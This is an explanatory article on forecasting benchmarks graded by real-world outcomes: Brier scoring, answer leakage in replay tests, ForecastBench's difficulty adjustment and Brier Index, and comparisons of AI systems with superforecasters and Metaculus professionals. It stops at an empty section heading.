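# Forecasting benchmarks graded by real-world outcomes, and whether they can measure superhuman prediction

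## How an event can grade a forecast

A forecasting benchmark is a test in which forecasters give probabilities for future events and are scored once it is known whether the events happened. Researchers use these tests to compare people with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT.

Most other tests of AI use an answer key, a list of correct answers that people have before the test begins. For example, a chemistry examiner writes a problem, solves it and checks the model's answer against the solution. This works until the model is better at chemistry than the examiner, who may then mark a correct answer wrong or have no solution to check it against. Such a test has a tester's ceiling, a level of ability above which human testers can no longer tell a better answer from a worse one.

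A forecasting question doesn't need an answer key, because the outcome later supplies the answer. Nobody knows that answer when someone writes the question, including the writer. A forecaster who understands the subject far better than the writer can still show it by predicting the outcome more accurately. People still have to word the question and look up the outcome in a record, but neither task requires skill at forecasting.

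### One question, from wording to score

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) asks whether the first official estimate of UK economic growth in the second quarter of 2026 will exceed 0.6%, the first estimate for the quarter before. The forecast date is 1 July 2026. The quarter had ended the day before, so any growth had already happened, but the date that matters to a forecaster is 13 August, when the Office for National Statistics (ONS) would publish its estimate.

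The question's wording fixes a source, a threshold and a date. Wang and colleagues set the threshold by rule, so the question writer can't choose one that favours a particular answer. For official statistics, the threshold is the latest first-release value before the forecast date. The forecaster then gives a probability of Yes between 0 and 1.

On 13 August the estimate came out at 0.4%, so the answer was No (Investment Week, *'Resilient' UK economy registers 0.4% growth in GDP in Q2 2026*, 2026). Forecasters call the official decision on a question's answer, made after the event, its resolution. On 30 September the ONS's *GDP quarterly national accounts, UK* (2026) raised the figure to 0.5%. That revision didn't change the answer, but one from 0.6% to 0.7% would have. A question about "growth in the second quarter" that didn't specify the first estimate would then have had two defensible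 answers. Resolutions can also be wrong. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points to mistaken or disputed resolutions on the betting site Polymarket, and to an error rate of 1–5% in one dataset where an AI search tool looked up the outcomes.

The usual grade is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where Yes counts as 1 and No as 0. A forecaster who gave the GDP question 0.2 scores 0.04, and one who gave it 0.7 scores 0.49. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens. The benchmark averages these scores over all questions, and lower is better.

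### Why honest reporting is best

Suppose the true chance of an event, given what anyone could know on the forecast date, is p, and the forecaster says r. With probability p the event happens and the score is (1−r)². With probability 1−p it does not, and the score is r². The expected score is

p(1−r)² + (1−p)r² = p(1−p) + (r−p)².

The term p(1−p) comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, and the forecaster cannot change it. The other term is the squared difference between the stated chance r and the true chance p, so it is zero only when r = p. Stating a chance above or below p makes the expected score worse. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. For an event with a true chance of 0.7, the expected scores are as follows.

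| Forecaster says | Score if it happens | Score if it does not | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The tester doesn't need to know that the true chance was 0.7 to compare two forecasters. When both answer the same question, the p(1−p) term is the same for each and cancels, so the one whose probabilities are closer to the true chances scores better on average. But a forecaster who says 0.6 still beats one who says 0.7 whenever the event doesn't happen, which is three times in ten, so it takes many questions to detect an expected difference of 0.01.

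Some papers report plain accuracy, the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, which treats forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 the same. The Brier score also has weaknesses, and Paleka and colleagues explain two of them. Honest forecasts give the best expected score, but a contestant may care more about coming first. Many questions about US policy in 2025 depended on the 2024 presidential election, so a forecaster in September 2024 who treated one result as certain had a fair chance of ranking first and a fair chance of scoring very badly, while an honest forecaster would probably finish somewhere in between. The winner of a 2022 contest admitted to choosing answers in roughly this way.

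The other weakness is that the score depends heavily on the mix of questions. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with a true base rate of 50% and 50 about rare events with a base rate of 5%. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but only gives the base rate on the other questions averages about 0.125. A forecaster who only gives the base rate on the rare events but lowers the score on the other questions from 0.25 to 0.15 averages about 0.1, and looks better. A Brier score of 0.12 therefore means little without another forecaster's score on the same questions.

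### Superforecasters and prediction markets

Superforecasters are people of any profession with a record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The term comes from psychologist Philip Tetlock's research. Benchmark builders recruit superforecasters as the expert standard for AI. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which Tetlock co-authored, introduced one such benchmark.

A prediction market is an exchange for contracts on events. If a contract pays one dollar when the event happens and trades at 70 cents, the price can be read as a forecast of about 70%, and anyone who thinks that is too low can buy. Polymarket and Kalshi are the best-known exchanges. The price is a demanding standard. Wang and colleagues cite research finding that roughly 69% of Polymarket's users lose money, so a forecaster who only matches the price may already do better than most of them. Exchanges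 also keep price histories, which show what the crowd believed at any past moment.

An AI model that finds the market price can copy it and match the crowd without doing any forecasting. Paleka and colleagues warn that claims of human-level performance may therefore be circular. They would prefer to give everyone the price and measure how much a model improves on it.

### How the outcome leaks into a test

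Grading by events works only if the forecaster does not already know the outcome. Leakage occurs when information about the outcome reaches the model before it makes its forecast. The strictest protection is a live test, in which forecasters submit their probabilities before the event, when there is no outcome to leak. Karger and colleagues built ForecastBench entirely from questions that had no known answer at the time of the forecast, and Paleka and colleagues call this procedure the gold standard.

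Live tests, however, take weeks or months to produce results, and developers may have replaced the model by then. Models tested in different months also face different questions. Many researchers therefore use replay tests, also known as backtests, in which they take events that have already resolved, choose a past forecast date and try to hide all later information from the model. The GDP question comes from such a test. Several of the models that Wang and colleagues tested on it came out in September 2026, after the ONS had published the answer. A replay test gives scores at once, and researchers can run it again on each new model, but later information can leak to the model in several ways.

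A model may have learned the outcome in training. Asked today who won the 2022 football World Cup, a model will name Argentina with near-certainty because its training data included the match reports, as Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) observe in *HINDCAST*. Developers state a knowledge cutoff date as guidance for users, but a model may know of later events. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, normally denied knowing of any event after October 2023. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November, though they concede that it might have guessed, since the press was already discussing a visit in October. The model's release date is a firm limit on what it can know, provided that nobody later adds news to its standing instructions.

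Web search is a larger source of leaks. Google and other engines let users limit results to pages from before a given date, but site owners update old pages, and sidebars on old articles carry new headlines. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested date filters on almost 400 resolved questions. For 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page directly gave away the answer. A model's Brier score was 0.24 with clean pages and 0.10 with pages that leaked strongly or outright. Even when a search returns only old pages, the results can hint at the answer because the engine ranks them using current information. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic.

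The choice of questions can also leak answers, and filtering pages won't prevent it. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. If the question appears in a replay test held in 2025, a model can infer that the answer is No, because the test contains only resolved questions and a Yes could not yet have been confirmed. Paleka and colleagues found this kind of flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset and at least 10% in another. They propose keeping a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. Questions written from news reports after the event are worse, because they tend to concern things that happened and to contain details nobody would have asked about beforehand. One such question was about a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit.

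### How replay tests try to hide the future

The simplest protection is to give the model a closed archive instead of the web. Ye and colleagues collected about 18 million Reddit posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026 in fixed monthly snapshots, and let the model read only what users had written before the forecast date. They took their questions from Polymarket and used the market price on the same date as the human forecast. This stops leakage through search but limits the model to what Reddit users discussed.

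Wang and colleagues wanted to keep access to the wider web, so they added filtered live search to an archive of some 20 million news pages. A separate language model reads each page and judges whether its contents were public before the forecast date, without seeing the question or the answer. It withheld 16% of the pages. When they repeated the check more carefully on about 3,000 pages, they found only 14 that disclosed later information but had not been withheld. Leaks through the web can hardly explain most of the improvement that the models got from research, because the archive alone produced about four-fifths of it.

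*ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) avoids the reconstruction by recording search results before the events. From 14 September 2026, Tao and colleagues sent queries about 150 open market questions to four commercial search services every two days and stored the results. After the questions resolved, models read the stored results in order and made forecasts as if the outcomes were still unknown. To measure the leakage that this method prevents, Tao and colleagues also repeated some searches after the outcomes were known, using date filters. The filtered results practically stated the outcome for 43% to 92% of the questions, depending on the service. One model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 0.224 on the results recorded in advance and 0.080 on the filtered results that leaked the most, where lower is better. The market price scored 0.176 on the full set. A replay score far better than the market's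 is therefore a reason to check for leaks before concluding that the model forecasts well. The design's weakness is that someone must start recording before the events, and models can't later run searches that weren't recorded.

Even when the archive is sealed, the choice of questions can bias the scores. Ye and colleagues kept only markets for which the earlier Reddit posts strongly supported the side that later won. Wang and colleagues object that this favours questions whose answers are already in the archive. The objection seems right, because a forecaster at the time could not have known which questions those would be. The selection probably inflates the score of any model that reads the archive. Wang and colleagues have a smaller problem of the same sort, since they wrote some of their own questions knowing the outcomes. Their results also depend on the models' training cutoffs, several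 of which they had to estimate. To check whether the models already knew the outcomes, they made them forecast without any research. The best model scored 55.0 on the Brier Index, a rescaled Brier score on which always saying 50% earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100. That rules out widespread knowledge of the outcomes, but not a leak on a few questions.

With these protections in place, research still helps. It lowered the Brier score of eight of the nine models in the Reddit test, by 23% for the one that gained most, and it improved all eight models that Wang and colleagues tested. How much it helps depends on what people had written beforehand. For example, when the question was whether a particular song would top the Billboard chart, the answer was nearly always No. Models without Reddit stayed near that base rate and were usually right, while models with Reddit treated fans' excitement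 as evidence and moved away from it.

All the models that Tao and colleagues tested did worse than the market price, and the best of the four main ones scored 0.217 on the last forecast before each event. Wang and colleagues had 54 questions with a matching Polymarket contract, and six of their eight models did roughly as well as the price on these. The difference is unsurprising given the set-ups. The models in Wang and colleagues' study chose their own searches, up to 100 steps per question, while those in Tao and colleagues' study read extracts that someone else's queries had found. Tao and colleagues had an AI judge examine the cases where the models fell furthest behind the market, and it attributed them to missed public information nearly three times as often as to misreading. In one example of misreading, the question was whether more than 225 ships would pass through the Panama Canal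 in a week. Every model had read that the canal's limits allowed 226 at most, but three of them still put the probability between 0.43 and 0.60, when the market price was 0.06.

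## How ForecastBench asks, resolves and scores its questions

ForecastBench is a live test run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). It is almost entirely automated, with software that collects questions every night, releases a set of them every two weeks and updates the scores as outcomes arrive.

### Where the questions come from

At midnight UTC the software adds new questions to a question bank, records the latest prices and data, and removes questions that have resolved. A language model sorts the questions by subject and filters out poor ones. The bank held 6,435 questions when Karger and colleagues described it in 2024.

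Market questions come from four websites where people already make forecasts. Polymarket and Manifold are prediction markets, while Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative combine their users' stated probabilities without trading. ForecastBench treats the crowd forecast from each site as a market price. The software gives priority to questions with a lot of activity, because these tend to be better written. A Metaculus question from September 2025 asked whether the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention would report at least 10,000 human cases of H5 bird flu in the United States before 1 January 2026.

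For dataset questions, the software fills in a template from a regularly updated data series, so no one has to know the subject or judge what would make a good question about it. The data come from ACLED (political violence and protests), FRED and DBnomics (economic statistics), Yahoo! Finance (share prices) and Wikipedia (for example, lists of sports records). A question from the same September round asked whether the Philippines would have more riots in the 30 days before 27 December 2025 than in an average 30-day period over the previous year or so.

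Forecasters answer each dataset question for up to eight dates: 7, 30, 90 and 180 days after forecasts are due, and one, three, five and ten years after. They give only one forecast for each market question, because it has its own deadline.

### A forecasting round

The software draws the questions for a round ten days before forecasts are due, which leaves time to survey human forecasters. It also records a freeze value for each question, which is the crowd forecast or the data value at that moment. This value is ten days old when an AI system reads it, because AI teams can't download the questions until the due date. *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, explains that the questions become available at midnight UTC and that teams must submit their forecasts before the next midnight. Karger and colleagues chose this short window to make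 cheating harder.

In the 2024 design, a round had 1,000 questions, and half of them combined two events, such as a record high in the US stock market and a US recession. Forecasters gave a probability for each of the four ways the two events could turn out, so they had to consider how one affected the other. A pair of dataset questions required 32 forecasts, four for each of eight dates. A full round required about 11,250 forecasts, according to the team's conference slides, ForecastBench (2025).

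The current design has no combination questions, so it no longer tests whether a forecaster understands how events depend on each other. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) describes a round as 250 market questions and 250 dataset questions. A forecaster makes at most 2,250 forecasts per round.

In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) announced three changes for the autumn: new forecasts from superforecasters, updated dataset questions, and quantile questions. A quantile question asks for a number, such as the share-price rise that has only a 5% chance of being exceeded. These changes don't seem to have produced published results yet. Chai, Liao and colleagues, in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*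 (2026), used questions resolved by 16 September and still describe rounds of market and time-series questions every two weeks. On 19 November, in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander reported on conversations with FRI staff, but his source for ForecastBench was still the July announcement.

### How the answers arrive

For market questions, ForecastBench uses the platform's official resolution. The 2024 design scored forecasts on unresolved questions against the previous day's crowd forecast, which rewarded agreement with the crowd. The leaderboard now counts only resolved questions.

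For dataset questions, the software looks up the latest value in the data series and keeps doing so after the date has passed, so a revision can change the answer and everyone's score. Revisions couldn't affect the GDP question in the previous section because it specified the first official estimate.

The last questions from the first round, held in July 2024, won't resolve until 2034. In April 2026, the forecasting company Good Judgment pointed out in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that only a fraction of the questions had resolved, mostly dataset questions with short horizons. The scores therefore provide little evidence so far about forecasting several years ahead.

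### Correcting for difficulty

Forecasters on ForecastBench often answer different questions. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, has no questions in common with the superforecasters, who made their forecasts in July 2024. This can greatly affect their scores, because some questions are far easier than others. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) found that question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variation in scores.

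FRI therefore uses a difficulty-adjusted Brier score. For each forecast, it calculates

adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty of all questions.

Subtracting each question's difficulty makes scores on easy and hard questions comparable. The last term is the same for every forecaster and returns the result to the usual scale.

On a market question, the difficulty is the squared error of the probability implied by the market price on the day forecasts are due. If that probability is 0.8 and the event doesn't happen, the difficulty is 0.64. A forecaster who said 0.7 has a Brier score of 0.49, and subtracting the difficulty gives −0.15. Before the last term is added, a negative number means the forecaster did better than the market.

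Dataset questions have no market price, so FRI estimates their difficulty from the scores of all the forecasters who answered them. It uses a two-way fixed-effects model, which splits each score into a part for the forecaster and a part for the question:

b<sub>ij</sub> = α<sub>i</sub> + γ<sub>j</sub> + ε<sub>ij</sub>

Here b<sub>ij</sub> is the Brier score of forecaster i on question j, α<sub>i</sub> is the forecaster's general tendency to make errors, γ<sub>j</sub> is the question's difficulty, and ε<sub>ij</sub> is the part of the score that α<sub>i</sub> and γ<sub>j</sub> don't explain. The software finds the values of α and γ that best fit all the scores.

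This makes it possible to compare forecasters who have no questions in common. For example, Ann scores 0.10 on question 1 and 0.20 on question 2. Bob answers only question 1 and scores 0.12, while Carla answers only question 2 and scores 0.18. Bob's raw score is better than Carla's, but judging by Ann's scores, question 2 is harder by 0.10. Bob did 0.02 worse than Ann on question 1, and Carla did 0.02 better than Ann on question 2, so Carla is 0.04 ahead of Bob after the adjustment.

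The estimate will be wrong if Ann happens to be unusually good at questions like question 1. On ForecastBench, the superforecasters and a recent model are compared through a series of other models, and Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that rankings become less certain as the overlap shrinks. FRI tested the method on simulated forecasters whose true skill it knew. The adjusted scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with true skill, against 0.64 for ordinary Brier scores.

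### The Brier Index

A difficulty-adjusted score of 0.086 means little to most readers. In March 2026 FRI began to publish a Brier Index instead, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduced in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

The scale runs from 0, for being certain and wrong every time, to 100, for being certain and right every time. Always saying 50% scores 50. A Brier score of 0.086 becomes 70.6, which is what someone would score by giving 70.6% to every event that happened and 29.4% to every event that didn't. A forecaster who says 51% for every event that happens and 49% for every event that doesn't is on the right side every time but scores only 51, so the index is not the percentage of questions the forecaster got right.

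Kučinskas and colleagues wrote that the index, like the Brier score, was strictly proper. The Forecasting Research Institute conceded the mistake after a reader objected. On a single question about an event with a true chance of 70%, a forecaster who reports 70% can expect an index of 58, while one who reports 100% can expect 70. Murphy notes that the incentive to exaggerate disappears as the number of questions grows, because the square root comes after the averaging.

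The overall score gives market and dataset questions equal weight, however many of each have resolved, so the superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions count as much as their 521 dataset questions. The software seems to average the two Brier scores before it takes the square root. In April 2026 the superforecasters scored 63.9 on dataset questions and 80.3 on market questions. The plain average is 72.1, but the leaderboard showed 70.9, which is what averaging the Brier scores first gives. Because the averaging comes first, converting Brier scores to the index can't change anyone's rank.

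### Three leaderboards and a 50-day wait

The tournament leaderboard is the main one. Teams may use web search, special training, several models at once or any other method, and they get the freeze values in the question file. FRI usually refers to this leaderboard when it compares AI with superforecasters.

The baseline leaderboard measures how well models forecast without tools, special training or market prices. Because these models can't look up a price, FRI uses the fixed-effects model to set the difficulty of their market questions too. FRI has said it plans to retire this leaderboard.

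New entries wait 50 days before they appear on the tournament leaderboard, because FRI found that it needs about that long to estimate their accuracy reliably. By then, only the 7-day and 30-day forecasts on an entry's first dataset questions have resolved. The preliminary leaderboard uses only dataset questions and includes an entry once at least 225 of them have resolved, typically after about ten days. An entry can therefore lead the preliminary leaderboard before anyone knows how well it does on market questions.

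### What a market score measures

Forecasters on the tournament leaderboard start with the market price for each market question, which is already a good forecast. In October 2025 Bastani and colleagues reported that GPT-4.5, then the best AI model on market questions, mostly repeated this price. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. It gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median difference from the price was half a percentage point.

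A high correlation alone would be weak evidence of copying, because about half of the market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, and any sensible forecaster will be close to the market on these. The exact matches are stronger evidence.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses FRI's published data and code to calculate how good a score a forecaster can get by copying market prices. It distinguishes two prices. The shown price is the freeze value in the question file, which is ten days old on the due date. The scoring price is the price on the due date, which FRI uses to set the difficulty. The scoring price is a better forecast because it reflects ten more days of news. On 3,175 resolved questions for which Dominus had both prices, the shown price had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the scoring price 0.0767.

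A forecaster who submitted the scoring price every time would have exactly the market's error. Subtracting the difficulty would leave zero, and adding the average difficulty of all market questions would give a score of 0.0769, as of August 2026. Copying the shown price instead would add about 0.0076 of error.

| Forecast submitted every time | Adjusted Brier score | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|
| Shown price, ten days old | 0.0845 | 70.93 |
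| Scoring price, from the due date | 0.0769 | 72.26 |

Dominus says a system that copies market prices could not reach a score of 72.26, because nobody was given the price used for scoring. That seems too strong, since a system with web search can look up the current price on the due date. Bastani and colleagues had already pointed out that this would work better than copying the old price.

Of the 273 entries on the tournament leaderboard in August, 204 scored no better than they would have by copying the shown price, and 239 no better than by copying the scoring price. Dominus also ran a statistical test on 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions each, and found that 442 did significantly worse than the scoring price. The post says that they lost to the price they "were handed", but the test used the later, more accurate scoring price, which is harder to beat.

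No entry was significantly better than the scoring price after a correction for the number of tests. The correction is needed because some of the 527 entries will look good by luck. About 90 entries were not clearly worse than the price. If none of these had a real advantage, about two would still be expected to pass a test without the correction, and two did. One was a system from the company Cassi AI, whose Brier score was 0.0220 better than the market's. The other was the superforecasters' median forecast, which was 0.0173 better.

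Dominus argues that these two should be judged without the correction, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This is convincing for the superforecasters, whom FRI chose as the human standard before it had any scores, but less so for Cassi's system, which FRI singled out because it was doing well on much the same data. Still, the correction is strict, and an entry that fails the corrected test may be better than the market. The superforecasters' result rests on only 57 questions, so even a real advantage would be hard to confirm.

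FRI runs its own models twice on the same questions, with and without the freeze value, which shows how much the price contributes. Their typical market index was 68.1 with the freeze value and 51.5 without it, hardly better than the score for always forecasting 50%. They would have scored higher still by copying the price unchanged. These models had no web search, so the comparison doesn't show how a system that can do research would perform without the price. The superforecasters also received the freeze values, and some mentioned them in their reasoning. One wrote that the current price of 36% seemed about right.

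A market score is therefore best read as a measure of what a forecaster adds to the crowd's forecast. A forecaster who can tell when the market price is wrong will score better by departing from it. But an index of 70 on market questions may reflect no forecasting ability.

### Why the score of a fixed forecast can fall

The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they had made all their forecasts on one day in July 2024. The formula explains the drop. On their 57 resolved questions, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market had 0.1003. The difference is −0.0173. FRI then adds the average difficulty of all resolved market questions, including the many that the superforecasters never saw. In August this was 0.0769, so

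−0.0173 + 0.0769 = 0.0596, and (1 − √0.0596) × 100 ≈ 75.6.

In April the average difficulty was about 0.056. The market's errors were larger on the questions that resolved over the next four months, which raised the average by about 37%.

| | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' error minus the market's | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
| Average difficulty of all market questions | 0.0561 | 0.0769 |
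| Adjusted Brier score | 0.0388 | 0.0596 |
| Superforecasters' Brier Index | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| Brier Index of the scoring price | 76.3 | 72.3 |

Every other forecaster's market index depends on the same average, so an index from April can't be compared with one from August. Even the gap between two forecasters' indexes on the same day can be misleading. The superforecasters' lead over the scoring price shrank from 4.0 points to 3.3, although the difference between their Brier scores stayed the same, because taking the square root makes the same difference smaller when errors are larger.

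The adjustment also assumes that a forecaster's advantage over the market doesn't depend on how hard the question is, but Dominus found that it does. When the market's error is larger by 0.10, the average forecaster's error is larger by only about 0.07, so a set of hard questions gives a forecaster some advantage. This hardly affects the superforecasters, whose −0.0173 would become −0.0179 if corrected for their mix of questions. Dominus recommends that FRI show the copying score on the leaderboard and quote the difference from the market alongside the index. The difference doesn't change when other people's questions resolve.

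## How AI systems compare with the best human forecasters

All the superforecaster scores on ForecastBench come from one experiment in July 2024. Karger and colleagues put 200 questions to 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters, and the superforecasters could also discuss the questions as a group. For each question, the researchers took each group's median forecast and scored it as if it came from a single forecaster.

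The superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.096, compared with 0.121 for the public's and 0.122 for the best AI model. The model therefore did about as well as a crowd of ordinary people. If it had been as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap this large between their scores would have occurred by chance less than once in a thousand times.

In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported that superforecasters were still ahead of the best model, GPT-4.5, scoring 0.081 to its 0.101 (lower is better). These scores are adjusted for question difficulty, so they are not comparable with the 2024 figures.

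### The July 2026 finding

By July 2026 the gap between AI systems and superforecasters had become hard to detect. The Forecasting Research Institute announced that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind had likely reached parity. Cassi's system, the best of them, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and filters it. Several models then make forecasts, and another model uses their reasoning to produce a final probability.

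AI systems had already matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. In July, Cassi's system became the first AI to rank above them on market questions too. FRI considers market questions a better test of human-like skill because they often require judgment about one-off events, while dataset questions reward looking up figures and working out base rates. On dataset questions alone, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, and FRI thinks many of them are probably better at such questions.

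The superforecasters still had the best overall score, so the claim of parity is based on statistical tests. The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, meaning that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would put the superforecasters at least this far ahead 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.15 and 0.16 for xAI's two entries and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. All four are above 0.05, the usual threshold for calling a difference significant.

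A high p-value doesn't prove that two forecasters are equal, because a small sample can produce one even when the difference is real. Suppose a coin that lands heads 60% of the time gives six heads in ten tosses. A fair coin gives six or more heads in 38% of such trials, so the test wouldn't detect the bias. To demonstrate parity, FRI would have to choose a gap small enough to ignore and then show that the true gap is smaller. The p-values for xAI and Google DeepMind, if anything, slightly favor a real difference. Still, the superforecasters' lead was clear in 2024, and two years later the test could no longer confirm it.

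FRI cautions that the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation from 2024 that becomes less reliable with time, that the scores may shift as more questions resolve, and that the confidence intervals overlap substantially. It says the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters to governments and companies, so it has a commercial interest in their staying ahead of AI. Its reply to the July announcement, *Not So Fast*, argues that AI developers are comparing their systems with a fixed set of human forecasts from 2024. The superforecasters worked "largely alone, with minimal updating" that year, whereas they normally discuss a question and revise their forecasts as news arrives. The company cites randomised trials from the earlier Good Judgment Project in which teams consistently beat individuals.

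Good Judgment's description of the experiment is a little unfair, since the experiment included the discussion stage. The AI systems also get only one forecast per question in each round, so the rule against updating applies to both sides. But Good Judgment is right that the score doesn't measure how well a team of superforecasters does when it can follow a question for weeks.

A more serious problem is that current AI systems and the superforecasters have not forecast any of the same questions, as Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* pointed out before the July announcement. FRI also compares every AI system with the same single round of human forecasts, so if the superforecasters were unlucky in July 2024, every system looks better than it is.

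That article also quotes from a survey that FRI published in February 2026. One respondent warned that, with new AI entries every two weeks, "eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". Luck could explain why one system edged ahead on market questions, but it is a less convincing explanation for several companies' systems coming close at about the same time, unless the human score was inaccurate. In the same survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench standard by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. With several systems already level or nearly level five months later, AI may beat the standard even before 2028.

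Good Judgment also asks whether the top systems do any forecasting of their own or mostly repeat market prices, as GPT-4.5 did. In Dominus's August recount, Cassi's system scored better than the market price on the due date, which it could not have done by copying that price. This partly answers the question, though the lead is small enough that luck may have helped.

Good Judgment cites a Financial Times replay test of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024 as evidence that AI relies on markets. The AI system did about as well as the market and, according to its written reasoning, relied heavily on market trackers. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025, for example, they put the chance of a rate cut at 100% while the market's estimate stayed in the low 90s, and the Fed cut rates. This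 evidence is thin because the Fed holds only eight scheduled meetings a year, and on the September question a forecast of 92% had a Brier score less than 0.01 worse than a perfect forecast. A forecaster who gives chances of 100% will also have a perfect score until one of those forecasts is wrong.

Good Judgment also objects to the choice of questions. FRI's examples of market questions include whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. Good Judgment calls these dataset questions "in market clothing", because sports databases hold most of what a forecaster needs. It would rather use questions from people with real decisions to make. It also says that in its work for clients, it has not found AI to match superforecasters. Outsiders can't check that sample, which the company admits is small.

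FRI had apparently not yet reported results by early December from its new round with superforecasters, which would test people and AI on the same questions again. The results may be harder to interpret than those of 2024 because, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), top human forecasters now use AI for research. Unless FRI forbids this, the human score will partly reflect what AI can do.

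### Professionals and bots on the same questions

In its reply, Good Judgment also said that professional forecasters were beating AI "by a large margin" in tournaments run by the forecasting platform Metaculus. That was true of the results available at the time, but Metaculus has since reported two much closer seasons.

The tournament series, FutureEval, doesn't need ForecastBench's statistical adjustments because bots and humans answer the same questions at nearly the same time. The bots are programs that students, hobbyists and companies build around language models to forecast automatically. Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results* (September 2026) reports that 173 bots competed on 297 questions in spring 2026. Ten Pro Forecasters, chosen for their record on Metaculus and for explaining their reasoning clearly, answered a random 99 of these questions. They had three days for each question,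 and the bots made their forecasts in the last hour and a half. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts so that no bot could copy them.

It then combined the ten Pros into one team and the ten best bots into another, using the median for yes-or-no questions. To avoid favouring bots that had been lucky against the Pros, Metaculus picked the bot team by its results on the other questions. For each question the bot team's score is

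100 × ln(b/p),

where b is the probability that the bot team gave to the outcome that occurred, and p is the probability that the Pros gave to it. If the bots said 60% and the Pros 75%, the score is about −22. Zero means that the two teams did equally well, and a positive score means that the bots did better.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
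| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | about −7 to 6 |

For the first four seasons the bots showed no clear progress. In the second quarter of 2025 they typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, and Metaculus reported a p-value of 0.00001 for the Pros' lead. By spring 2026 the gap was about 1%.

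Better models and better software around them each account for some of this. In mid-2025 a simple bot that Metaculus built from a standard prompt and OpenAI's o3 model came second of 96. In spring 2026 the best bot with the standard prompt came only 18th, behind bots with more elaborate research and forecasting steps. The Pros still did better on 64% of the spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots were ahead on numeric questions and behind on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, although there were too few of each kind to be sure.

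*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the latest score as −0.26, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. Both the small change since spring and the Pros' remaining lead could easily be luck. The summer interval in the table is estimated from the p-value. It is wider than the spring interval, so the summer result, which shows the smallest gap, is less certain than the spring one. The Pros could still be several points better or worse than the bots.

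Individual rankings favour the humans more than team comparisons do. In spring, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot. In summer, four did, and Pros took six of the top ten places. This is partly because combining forecasts helped the bots. The best spring bot scored −4.51 on its own against the Pro team, while most teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. But adding weak bots makes a team worse, and in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

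The individual rankings also favour the Pros in two ways. The Pros could see and discuss one another's forecasts, so each Pro's forecast drew on the group. Metaculus also ranks by total score, which penalises missed questions. One of Preseen's bots had a higher average in spring than six of the ten Pros but came 15th because it answered only 71 questions, which also makes its average less reliable.

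### The Metaculus Cup

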